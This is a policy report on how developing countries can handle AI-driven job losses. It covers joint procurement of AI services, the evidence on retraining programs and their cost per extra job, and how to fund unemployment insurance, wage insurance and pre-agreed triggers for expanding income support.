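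Joint vaccine buying offers a better model. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines jointly for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1979, and every member, however small, pays the same price. During the Covid-19 pandemic, EU countries bought AstraZeneca's vaccine together for about $2 a dose, while South Africa agreed to $5.25 on its own. The EU had also helped pay for the vaccine's development, so joint buying doesn't explain the whole difference.

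COVAX, the worldwide vaccine pool, fared worse. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half that number. Rich countries had already bought directly from manufacturers, and India halted exports by the pool's main supplier.

Coalitions tend to break because the members with the best outside options gain least from staying. A provider can speed this up by offering one large member a private discount. To prevent that, members can require that a better price for one applies to all. They also need a deadline, since a country without a deal may lose patience and sign alone.

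For AI, a shared contract is probably more useful than a shared purchase, because there is no limited supply to divide and each country can still choose its own products. Spanish-speaking countries, for example, could use the same language tests, occupational codes for usage data and notice period. Shared terms would also cost providers less to meet, and separate rules in every country could lead companies to abandon the smaller markets.

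### Signs of a bad deal

A deal that has produced only announcements after a year has probably stalled. For free subscriptions, the ministry should count how many people still use them after three months and how many pay when the offer ends. If most let them lapse, the tool wasn't worth its price to them, and renewing the subscriptions at public expense would be hard to defend.

Firms, like government agencies, can keep a fallback credible by running a small share of their work on it. If a provider raises its price at renewal and no customer switches, the fallback is probably too weak or too hard to adopt.

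Data-center deals need open bids and published incentives. In Indonesia, officials rigged the tender for a temporary national data center in return for kickbacks, costing the state 140.8 billion rupiah (almost $9 million). If a company asks for a bigger discount before it has met its first targets, the government should compare the cost per job with the original promise before agreeing.

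## Retraining workers for jobs that exist

AI providers often include training in national deals because people who have taken a course use more AI, but a displaced accounts clerk needs a course that leads to a job. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum, 2025) lists vocational training among four main responses to AI for developing countries. *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries* (Carranza and McKenzie, 2023) suggests that training is popular with politicians partly because they can easily count the people who finish a course, while removing the obstacles that keep firms from hiring is much harder.

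### Train for what?

A ministry should start with the vacancies, then find out which skills applicants lack and which displaced workers could learn them quickly. Sometimes there are too few vacancies. In a Mexican survey of unemployed people who weren't looking for work, 4.6 times as many cited a lack of nearby jobs as the reason as cited their own lack of skills or experience.

How long a job has stayed open and whether the employer has raised the pay are better evidence of a skills shortage than what employers say. Carranza and McKenzie cite a 2023 survey in which 77% of employers in 41 countries said they struggled to find people with the right skills. But when researchers in Jordan tracked vacancies, only 6% took more than two weeks to fill.

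Take the city from the earlier example, which lost 7,000 jobs when foreign clients automated their calls and bookkeeping. Suppose the labor office finds these openings:

| Work | Open for two months or more | Displaced workers who could learn it in six months | Course places to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing assistants | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| Electricians' assistants | 900 | 400 | 400 |
| Support staff for AI systems | 300 | 1,500 | 300 |

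Training can fill at most 1,200 of these jobs, which would cost $1.2 million at $1,000 a person. Training all 7,000 people would cost $7 million and leave 5,800 of them with certificates for jobs that don't exist.

Some of the others need only help with their job search. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 23,549 people claiming unemployment benefits. A program to get them back to work faster saved the state $2.64 for every dollar spent, and older and lower-income workers gained the most. A country that pays few unemployment benefits would save less, but the help is cheap enough to offer widely.

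### Running a course

The training programs with the best measured results are American and prepare people for a particular local industry, such as healthcare or IT. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes how these programs operate, and most of their steps would work in other countries.

A ministry can work with employers to choose which sector to train people for. In Milwaukee, an association of employers and unions designs courses of two to eight weeks around requests from particular firms. A ministry can also ask employers to set the final test and promise interviews to everyone who passes. An employer that won't promise interviews probably has no vacancies.

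Retraining programs should screen applicants. The four providers in the WorkAdvance trial required reading and math skills somewhere between sixth-grade and high-school level. They also required applicants to attend interviews and information sessions, which tends to screen out less motivated people. But screening can be too strict, because the strongest applicants would find work without the course.

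**Courses should be short and pay an allowance.** WorkAdvance's IT course lasted 15 weeks. Someone who could earn $500 a month gives up $2,000 during a four-month course, and people without savings will drop out. An allowance of $250 a month would cost $1,000, as much as the teaching in the example. Money for moving can matter too. In Bangladesh, a month of garment training helped people much more when it came with assistance to move to the cities with the factories.

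Training programs should help place their graduates in jobs. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, describes a program that paired training with a job referral. It raised earnings by 37% and cut unemployment by 10 percentage points. A ministry can also hold back part of a training provider's fee until graduates have kept a job for six months. Carranza and McKenzie warn that many governments can't reliably measure whether graduates keep their jobs, and that the share they hold back is often too small to matter.

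**The office can measure a course's effect by comparing trainees with similar people who didn't get a place.** In the example, 1,500 people could learn to support AI systems but there are only 300 places, so the office can choose among them by lottery. The outcomes of the 1,200 who miss out show what would have happened to the trainees without the course. Groups of this size would usually be large enough to detect a 10-point gain in employment. The office can use social security records to track both groups without a survey.

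After a few lotteries, a country may be able to measure the effects of training from records alone. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026) uses tax records of all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what trainees would have earned without training, and checks the method against randomized trials. Effects varied widely between places and years, even within one program, and were largest where more trainees got jobs in the industry they trained for. Raj Chetty, one of the paper's economists, leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training, but the finding fits the other evidence.

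### What an extra job costs

A training program's placement rate says little by itself. If 60 of 100 trainees are working a year later, and 58 of 100 similar people who didn't take the course are too, the program found work for two people. The cost of each extra job is

cost per extra job = cost per trainee ÷ gain in employment rate

At $1,000 per trainee, training that raises employment by 2 percentage points costs $50,000 per extra job, and training that raises it by 10 points costs $10,000. Adding the $1,000 allowance doubles both figures. If each job pays $6,000 a year and the government collects 20% of that in tax, it recovers the $50,000 in about 42 years and the $10,000 in about eight. In the example country's worst case, training all 520,000 displaced workers would cost $520 million and produce 10,400 extra jobs with a 2-point gain or 52,000 with a 10-point gain.

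The lower figure is closer to what most programs achieve. David McKenzie's World Bank review, *The Iron Law of ALMPs*, covers randomized trials of active labor market policies in developing countries, including training, wage subsidies and help with job searches. The median gain in employment across 22 trials was 2 percentage points, and in 17 of them the result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most were too small to detect a 2-point gain reliably. If 13% of people would have found work anyway, a trial needs about 6,400 people in each group to do so.

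Newer trials of vocational training look somewhat better than early ones. Carranza and McKenzie report that training raised employment by an average of 2.3 percentage points in nine early studies, at a cost of $17,000 to $60,000 per extra job. Adding 14 recent studies raises the average to 4 points, with an 8% gain in earnings. But most government programs that trained at least 5,000 people a year raised employment by 2 points or less. Quality tends to fall as programs grow, and more graduates of the same course compete for the same openings.

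In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2015) combined more than 200 evaluations from around the world and found that effects were near zero at first but became more positive two to three years after the program ended. Effects grew most for programs that build skills. A ministry that judges a course after six months may therefore close a good one. Card and colleagues also found larger effects for women, but McKenzie found no consistent difference between men and women in developing countries, so the evidence there doesn't justify favoring either sex.

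All these costs per job assume that trainees don't take jobs other applicants would have gotten. If half of them do, the cost per additional job doubles. Displacement is less of a problem when the vacancies have been open for months.

### Why employer-led programs do better

Katz and colleagues reexamined four randomized evaluations of industry-focused programs, with 6,465 participants in all. Earnings rose by 14% to 38% in the year after training. In the three evaluations with longer follow-up, they were still 12% to 34% higher in the last year measured, between five and eleven years after people enrolled.

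Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs, because many participants would have found some kind of work anyway. The cost per extra job undervalues a program like this. The alternative is to ask how many years of extra earnings it takes to match the cost of the course:

| Program | Cost per person | Extra earnings per year | Years to match the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up, United States | $23,135 | $7,697 | 3 |
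| Vocational courses, Uganda | $470 | $73 | 6.4 |
| Government program, Côte d'Ivoire | $2,045 | $194 | 10.5 |

Year Up gives young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship, mostly in IT and finance. Its figures come from J-PAL. The Ugandan courses raised employment by 9 percentage points at a cost of about $5,200 per extra job, which is a good result by the first formula. But they need more than six years to pay for themselves, because they raise earnings by only $6 a month.

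In the seventh year, Year Up participants still earned 30% ($8,251) more than applicants who did not get a place, according to Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*. Per Scholas, which trains people for IT jobs, raised earnings by about 15% over ten years, but both of its trials took place at one site in the Bronx. One of the four WorkAdvance providers had little effect on earnings.

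These results apply to people who passed the screening, in cities with well-paid jobs to fill. Year Up costs nearly four times the $6,000 annual wage in the example country, so a ministry there would have to copy the method for far less money. Hiring local teachers at local pay might make that possible. The Ugandan courses were cheap and carefully run, but they trained only 697 people.

### Aid for workers displaced by imports

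The United States has the longest experience with retraining workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Its Trade Adjustment Assistance program (TAA) paid for training that could last more than two years and provided weekly allowances once unemployment benefits ran out. Evaluations have produced conflicting results on whether it worked.

*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarizes the official study of the program, which compared participants who lost their jobs around 2005 with similar unemployed people who weren't eligible. In the fourth year, participants earned $3,300 less than the comparison group as a whole and about the same as those in the group who had used up their unemployment benefits. The estimated net loss to society was about $54,000 per participant.

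*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) found that workers who received U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which funded retraining for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who did not. The study used the records of about 300,000 people. Some government investigators approved far more applications than others, so whether a worker got the aid depended partly on luck. Hyman could therefore compare similar workers from the same industry who did and didn't get it.

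Several differences explain the gap. The official study stopped after four years, and its participants had spent an average of 49 weeks in training, compared with 6 for nonparticipants. After training, they looked for work during the recession that began in late 2007, when many nonparticipants already had jobs. People who sign up for aid may also have worse prospects than their records show, which would make the program look worse than it was. Hyman's method handles that problem better, but its results come from borderline applications, on which two investigators might disagree.

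I would give Hyman's comparison more weight on whether the training helped, though it doesn't make TAA a bargain.

Hyman estimates an annual return of between 0% and 9.1%, and by the tenth year participants earned no more than nonparticipants. D'Amico and Schochet calculate that to come out ahead, participants would need to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group from the fifth year until retirement.

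The studies also differ on how long courses should be. Hyman found that gains faded only in states where training was short. In the official study, people who started training sooner did better, and the length of the training didn't seem to matter. Gains from the American industry programs lasted, even though the courses often took six months or less. A short course can probably have lasting effects if it leads straight to a better job where people keep learning.

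Younger participants had caught up with the comparison group by the fourth year, but older ones hadn't. TAA offered workers over 50 a wage supplement instead, which covered part of the difference if their new job paid less than their old one. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) cites a study that compared people just above and just below the age limit and found that the supplement raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought in more revenue than it cost.

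The greatest weakness of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was that it reached so few people. Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs, but in 2004–2006 TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of imports, and officials approved no applications in the program's first six years. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

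A ministry should offer training to anyone who has lost a job, whatever the cause, because it would be hard to prove that AI was responsible. When a call center loses a contract, for example, its agents won't know whether the client automated, found a cheaper supplier or went bankrupt. The training should also be open to young people who haven't found a first job, since they have no layoff to report.

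### Courses for the AI era

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of training under the main US public program. A later version reports that training raised the pay of people from highly exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moving to less exposed work, and less of it from courses in skills that complement AI. American employers were short of staff in 2022, so part of the increase may reflect how easy it was to find work.

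*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) reaches a much more negative conclusion about the same program, that it has largely failed to make workers resilient to automation. The two studies use different measures, since this one looks at an earlier wave of computerization. It found the best outcomes in employer-led programs, especially apprenticeships.

There is less evidence on courses in AI itself. In the hiring experiment *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), recruiters judged computer-generated CVs that differed only in details such as age, education and AI skills. Listing AI skills improved the chance of an interview, most of all for technical jobs, and the chance reached 72% for software engineers with an online certificate.

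A certificate that helps someone get an interview may not get them the job, and it loses its value as a signal once everyone has one. A two-hour national course like Malta's may teach people something useful, but it won't help them stand out to employers. A better course teaches AI as part of an occupation. For example, a bookkeeper could practice finding errors in a model's entries, and an electrician could practice using a model to read wiring diagrams.

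### Singapore, India and the Philippines

Singapore's SkillsFuture program gave every citizen aged 25 or over S$500 in training credit to spend on a wide range of courses. In 2017 a criminal syndicate used forged documents to claim nearly S$40 million from the program. In 2024 the government gave citizens aged 40 and over another S$4,000 (about $3,100), which they can spend only on courses chosen to improve job prospects. Those who take selected full-time courses can also get half their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years in total.

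SkillsFuture's large credit and allowance suit mid-career office workers, who have the most income to lose while they study, but few other importing countries could afford them. The program's minimum age of 40 makes it easy to evaluate, because 39-year-olds have similar prospects to 40-year-olds but don't get the extra credit. A country that copies the program should compare the earnings of people just below and just above the minimum age before it extends the credit to everyone.

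India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, requires an employer to pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for each worker it dismisses for business reasons. The fund passes the money to the worker within 45 days. This is fast, and no official has to decide why the job disappeared. But 15 days' pay is about $250 for someone on $6,000 a year, a quarter of the cost of the example course, and the worker doesn't have to spend it on training. People who resign under pressure or whose fixed-term contracts run out get nothing, and the code excludes most managers and better-paid supervisors. The fund is too new to have shown an effect on reemployment.

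The Philippine training agency, TESDA, has paid for "near-hire" courses for people who narrowly fail a call center's entry test, often because of their spoken English. This design is close to ideal, since the employer has a vacancy, the test identifies what the applicant lacks and the course is short. The weakness is that the courses lead to call center jobs, and although the sector is still growing, AI takes over simple calls first. Courses of the same design could prepare agents for harder work if employers commit to the vacancies.

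### A first job for beginners

Entry-level office work has long been a form of training as well as a job. As employers offer less of it, paid apprenticeships can replace the training, but someone has to cover the cost of employing beginners when there is no longer easy work for them to do.

Carranza and McKenzie cite evidence from Colombia that firms train too little because workers may leave for competitors. In West Africa, master craftspeople may teach apprentices slowly to avoid creating rivals. The problem is easy to see in numbers. Suppose an apprentice costs an employer $3,000 more than the apprentice's work is worth in the first year, and each later year brings the employer a profit of $1,500. If 40% of staff leave each year, the employer expects to recover

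$1,500 × (0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …) = $2,250

and loses $750 on each apprentice. If only 20% leave, it recovers $6,000 and would train people without help. A subsidy of about $750 in the first firm creates an apprenticeship, while in the second it is a gift.

An industry-wide levy can pay for this without general taxes. If employers with a combined 100,000 staff, each earning $6,000 a year, paid 0.25% of their wage bill, they would raise $1.5 million, enough for 2,000 such apprentices. Firms that hire other companies' trainees would share the cost of training them.

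In a study in Uganda, apprenticeships in firms helped at first, but the gains faded, while the gains from vocational courses grew and then held steady. The study attributes this to the apprentices having no certificate to show their next employer. Apprenticeships should therefore end with a test that other firms recognize. Such a test makes it easier for apprentices to leave, which is another reason to share the cost.

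### When training isn't working

The most common sign that retraining is failing is that people earn certificates but don't get jobs in the field. In the official study of the US Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program, 51% of participants earned a credential, compared with 21% of the comparison group, but after four years this had not raised their pay. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) reports that only 37% of those who trained for an occupation were working in it. The share was above half for healthcare practitioners but about a third for office and administrative support. If most graduates of a course are working in other occupations after six months, a ministry can stop enrolling people until employers have helped revise the course.

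Courses also go out of date. One that teaches people to write questions for a 2024 chatbot is little use in an office where AI agents now process whole claims. Employers can review the syllabus every six months. If they keep having to retrain graduates from scratch, the course is teaching the wrong things. Looking at the software on the classroom computers is another quick way to check whether a course is current.

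Carranza and McKenzie cite research suggesting that training can reduce employment if it raises graduates' hopes so high that they look only for work in the field they studied. Trainers can prevent some of this by showing applicants, before they enroll, what recent graduates earn.

Subsidies can also pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, as in the earlier apprenticeship example. This is most likely at large exporters that already run their own academies and least likely at small firms that have never trained anyone. The ministry can check whether a subsidized firm's training hours have risen more than those of similar firms without the subsidy.

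## Paying for income support and deciding when to expand it

In the city that lost 7,000 jobs, training could fill at most 1,200 vacancies. The other 5,800 people need money to live on while they look for work, and most importing countries have little to offer them. According to the World Bank, three in four people in low-income countries get no benefits if they lose their job. In many low- and middle-income countries, 60–80% of workers are outside formal social insurance.

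### Six kinds of support

The costs below are for someone who earned $500 a month. They assume three years of service for severance pay, six months of unemployment insurance at half pay, six months of cash transfers at $50 a month, and three months of public works at $200 a month plus another 50% for materials and supervisors.

| Support | Cost per person | Informal workers | Freelancers | Young people never hired |
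|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severance pay | $1,500, from the employer | No | No | No |
| Unemployment insurance | $1,500 | No | If the law lets them join | Only under a special rule |
| Savings account | The worker's own balance | If they can save small sums | Yes | No, the account is empty |
| Wage insurance | $1,800 over two years | No | No | No |
| Cash transfers | $300 | Yes | If the household qualifies | If the household qualifies |
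| Public works | $900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Severance pay costs the government nothing, but it is least reliable when a foreign client leaves, because the employer has just lost the income that would pay for it. If severance is one month's pay per year of service, a call-center agent who has worked for one year gets only $500. In the Philippines, agents on floating status get neither wages nor severance.

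Unemployment insurance pools risk, so a new employee can receive far more than they paid in. Denmark opens its scheme to groups that most countries leave out. According to Life in Denmark's official guide *Unemployment benefits*, self-employed people can join an insurance fund, and new graduates can claim a month after finishing their studies. Members normally have to belong for a year before they can claim. A country that lets freelancers join needs a similar rule, or many will sign up only when they start losing clients.

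Individual savings accounts follow workers from job to job, and workers gain nothing from false claims because the money is their own. But someone who saves 3% of a $500 monthly wage needs more than eight years to save $1,500. Chile deals with this by adding a shared solidarity fund to the individual accounts. Rwanda's EjoHeza, a long-term savings program, shows that people with irregular incomes will save if they can do it by phone with no minimum payment. It reached 3 million savers in five years.

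The American aid program for people displaced by imports offered wage insurance to workers over 50. The insurance paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, found that eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, mainly because they went back to work sooner. There was little sign that they ended up in worse jobs. A study of Virginia records, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), suggests that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects.

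The American program more than paid for itself, but a poorer country might not do as well. Suppose a clerk there who earned $500 a month takes a job at $350. A subsidy of half the difference is $75 a month, or $1,800 over two years. Eligible Americans spent almost four months less out of work over four years. With the same effect, the poorer country's government would gain about $1,200 per eligible worker, counting $250 a month in saved benefits and $70 in income tax. The program would at least break even if no more than two in three eligible workers drew the full subsidy. Employers could also underreport wages and pay the rest in cash, so the program suits countries with reliable payroll records.

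Cash transfers and public works reach people no employer has registered. Togo paid informal workers through its Novissi program soon after the pandemic began because most people could already receive money by phone. Cash is better for freelancers because it lets them keep looking for clients. Public works suit poor rural workers, but few displaced bookkeepers would gain from manual labor, which also takes time from their job search.

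No single program covers everyone, so a country with limited money could start with unemployment insurance for formal employees, cash transfers for poor households and a small allowance for young people looking for their first job. It could add wage insurance later.

### What Denmark does

Denmark combines easy dismissal, generous benefits and a duty to look for work, a mix known as flexicurity. Benefits last up to two years and replace up to 90% of earlier pay, but the 2026 maximum of 22,041 kroner a month (more than $3,000) makes them much less generous to well-paid office workers. People need to have earned about 26,620 kroner a month to get the maximum, according to *Unemployment benefits*, a guide from the Danish trade union 3F. An accountant who earned 44,000 kroner would get only half of that pay. Graduates get less. Those under 30 without children get 15,759 kroner a month, falling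 to 10,838 after three months, according to *Unemployment benefit rates* from Akademikernes A-kasse, a fund for university graduates.

In return, claimants have to record their job applications, meet caseworkers, join training or work programs and accept suitable jobs. Kreiner and Svarer (2022) argue in *Danish Flexicurity* that these duties made the system work. Before 1994, participation in the programs was voluntary and people could renew their benefits almost indefinitely. In the early 1990s, about 40% of claimants were either unavailable for work or not looking for it. Unemployment averaged more than 10% from 1980 to 1994 and 4.4% from 2006 to 2020.

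Denmark also shortened its benefits and moved more wage bargaining into individual firms, so the long-run fall can't be attributed to the duties alone. Randomized trials are better evidence. In the winter of 2005–06, two counties assigned newly unemployed people born in the first half of the month to earlier programs and more frequent meetings. After ten weeks, about 50% of them were still unemployed, compared with 60% of the others. The government's net gain was about $2,500 per person. Some people found work simply to avoid the program, and some may have taken jobs that the comparison group would otherwise have gotten. Trials with people who were ill or had been out of work for years had weaker results.

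Andersen (2019), in *The Danish labor market, 2000–2018*, concludes that the system also coped with the deep recession of 2008–09, despite heavy job losses.

Denmark spends nearly 2% of GDP on job-search help, training and subsidized work alone, while low-income countries spend an average of 1.6% on all social protection. A poorer country can't match Denmark's budget, but it can copy its meetings with jobseekers, which are cheap where wages are low. In a later Danish trial, individual meetings improved public finances more than group meetings or early training did. A poorer country can also assign people to new measures by date of birth, which costs nothing and lets it test whether the measures work.

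A country that borrows from Denmark's employment system should not copy its paperwork. *Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a 2025 reform agreement published by the Danish employment ministry, reports that caseworkers spent as long documenting meetings as holding them. The reform cuts about half a million of the 2.4 million meetings a year and lets caseworkers excuse one in four of the claimants closest to finding work. It should save 2.7 billion kroner a year.

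Governments should relax their dismissal rules last, because if they do so before the benefits work, employees take on more risk of losing their jobs and get nothing in return.

### A budget for 10 million workers

Suppose a country has 10 million formal workers who earn an average of $500 a month, and 2% of them lose their jobs in a year. Paying each of them half their old wage for six months costs

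10 million × 2% × 6 × $250 = $300 million

If 5% lose their jobs, the cost is $750 million. These are upper limits, because people who find work sooner stop claiming. If the average claim lasts four months, the totals fall to $200 million and $500 million.

The 2% assumption leaves little margin. If these 10 million people were the formal workers in the example country with 50 million, the high estimate of 520,000 jobs lost in three years would equal 1.7% of them a year. The fund also has to pay for layoffs unrelated to AI.

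Spread across all 10 million workers, $300 million is $30 each per year, or 0.5% of pay, and $750 million is $75, or 1.25%. Raising the contribution in a bad year would hit employers just when they are cutting staff, so a steady rate is better. At 0.75%, or $3.75 a month, the fund collects $450 million a year:

| | 2% lose their jobs | 5% lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $450 million | about $440 million |
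| Benefits | $300 million | $750 million |
| Change in reserves | +$150 million | −$310 million |

The fund's surplus from two normal years nearly covers the shortfall in one bad year, and the surplus from five normal years covers two bad years. If the bad year comes first, the government has to lend the fund about $310 million, so it should arrange a credit line when the scheme starts. A contribution on wages makes workers slightly more expensive compared with AI. A government concerned about this can pay part of the scheme's cost from the tax on profits.

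Caseworkers would add only 3% to the cost of benefits. If 200,000 people a year each claim for six months, about 100,000 claim at any time. Employing one caseworker for every 100 claimants, at $750 a month each, would cost $9 million a year. In the bad year, the country would need 2,500 caseworkers instead of 1,000, and training the extra staff takes time.

This fund pays nothing to people who never had a formal job. An allowance of $125 a month for six months would cost $75 million for 100,000 young job seekers. Paying $50 a month for six months to 800,000 informal workers, 2% of the other 40 million in the example country, would cost $240 million. General taxes have to fund both. The World Bank suggests redirecting some of the subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing, which cost about 8% of global GDP.

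### Triggers agreed in advance

A government can decide now what evidence will make it expand this support. The World Bank's Sahel program already works this way for climate shocks, sending families cash when early-warning indicators worsen. The thresholds below are starting points for a ministry to test on its own data from 2018 onward.

| Indicator | Source | Threshold, for two quarters in a row |
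|---|---|---|
| Entry-level postings in exposed occupations | Online job boards | 15% below the three-year average, compared with other occupations |
| Export contracts renewed at the same volume or more | Exporter survey | Below 80% by value, if 90% is normal |
| Hires under 26 in exposed jobs | Social security registrations | 20% below the three-year average, compared with other jobs |
| Payments abroad for AI | Bank and tax records | Double in a year while the wage bill in the same industries falls 3% |

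If one indicator crosses its threshold, the ministry surveys employers in that industry within a month. If two cross, it opens the allowance for young job seekers and hires caseworkers. If three cross, benefits in the affected occupations and districts last nine months instead of six. The extension ends after a year unless the indicators are still past their thresholds. The ministry should calculate the indicators by district as well as nationally.

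A fall like the 20% drop in some South Asian white-collar listings would cross the first threshold, but the 5.8% fall in rich countries would not. A downturn in technology spending could also trigger it, which is acceptable because people who can't find office work need support whatever the reason. False alarms would also cost fairly little. If 40% of claimants are still out of work after six months, extending support for all of them by three months would cost $60 million in a normal year and $150 million in a bad one.

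Setting rules in advance for when to expand income support saves time, which matters because the systems behind the payments take years to build. Such rules also make it harder for a well-connected industry to get help that freelancers don't, and they let the finance ministry set money aside. A government that decides during a crisis will be tempted to wait for proof that AI is responsible, and the evidence so far suggests this could take years.

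A weakness of fixed rules is that their indicators have only a few years of data, whereas drought indicators use decades of rainfall records. The law could let the minister extend benefits once, for six months, when the indicators miss something obvious. It should not let the minister cancel an extension that the rules have triggered.

Such indicators work only if people have a reason to register. In Denmark, where graduates can claim benefits, unemployment in April 2026 was 4.9% among 25- to 29-year-olds and 2.7% overall (Camarillo 2026, *Danish Jobless Rate Steady at 2.7% for 3th Month*). Where graduates cannot claim benefits, many never register.

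### Union agreements

Unions can win protection that starts before anyone loses a job. In October 2026 Norway's government signed an agreement on AI at work with unions and employers. According to Kommunal Rapport's *Ny arbeidslivsavtale om KI* (2026), the agreement aims to introduce AI in line with the country's tradition of cooperation at work. Skipperø's *Ny avtale om KI på jobb* (2026) reports that the three sides will work together on safe use.

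A national agreement of this kind still needs company agreements with specific terms, and employers often resist those. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes how two unions brought AI clauses into contract talks and how an arbitration ruling showed employers' opposition. In France, Christian Grolier of the union FO complains in *Intelligence artificielle dans la Fonction publique* (2026) that a draft agreement for the civil service has no binding protection for jobs. Grolier is a party to those talks, but his complaint suggests a good test for any agreement, which is whether it stops an employer from using the time AI saves as a reason to cut posts.

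Four terms are worth asking for:

- **Notice.** Ninety days' notice at full pay is worth $1,500 to someone on $500 a month, as much as six months of benefits at half pay.
- **Consultation.** The consultation clause for government purchases suits private employers too. The American health-care company Kaiser Permanente agreed to give workers a say in AI decisions, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*.
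- **Redeployment.** The employer offers other posts and cuts jobs only as people leave. If 20% of clerks leave each year, an office of 100 shrinks to 70 in about 19 months. Keeping the surplus clerks until then costs about $135,000, or nine months of the eventual saving.
- **Recall.** For a year, the employer offers any reopened job to the people it dismissed, at their old pay. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports a Forrester finding that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects half of those layoffs to be reversed, offshore or at lower wages.

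Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum cite a study of seven rich countries in which workers were more likely to say AI had improved their performance and working conditions if their company had consulted them. Companies that consult workers may be better employers in other ways, so consultation probably explains only part of the difference.

Redeployment can hurt people outside the union, because an office that shrinks only as people leave hires no beginners for 19 months. The agreement should therefore include a minimum number of trainees. Few workers in poorer countries have a union, but a government can require notice and consultation by law for those who don't.

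### When support fails

Low take-up is easy to miss because it looks like a saving. Wage insurance in Canada attracted few people, partly because they had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks. Germany required people to apply before they started the new job. If social security records show 10,000 dismissals in a quarter and only 3,000 people claim, officials should check the deadlines and forms before concluding that the other 7,000 don't need help.

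Automated checks can wrongly exclude people from benefits. Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum describe Dutch households that officials wrongly labeled as fraudsters, and eligible people in Sweden who lost unemployment benefits because of algorithm errors. A high share of successful appeals is a clear sign of wrongful exclusion, but only if people can appeal to a person in their own language. In parts of Africa, registration systems have defaulted to English, and remote communities without network coverage have lost access to benefits.

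Some claimants will work informally while they draw benefits. Regular meetings during working hours discourage this, since a street trader loses sales by attending, but honest claimants also lose time and have to pay bus fares. If many claims end in the week benefits run out, some people were probably already working or waiting to accept a job. A few may also have given up looking, so the office should call a sample of the people whose claims ended that week.

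Payment delays do the most immediate damage. If the first payment takes three months, a family with no savings may sell a motorcycle or take a child out of school. The office should publish the typical number of days from claim to payment. If that number passes 30, the office should pay a flat advance and check the details afterward.
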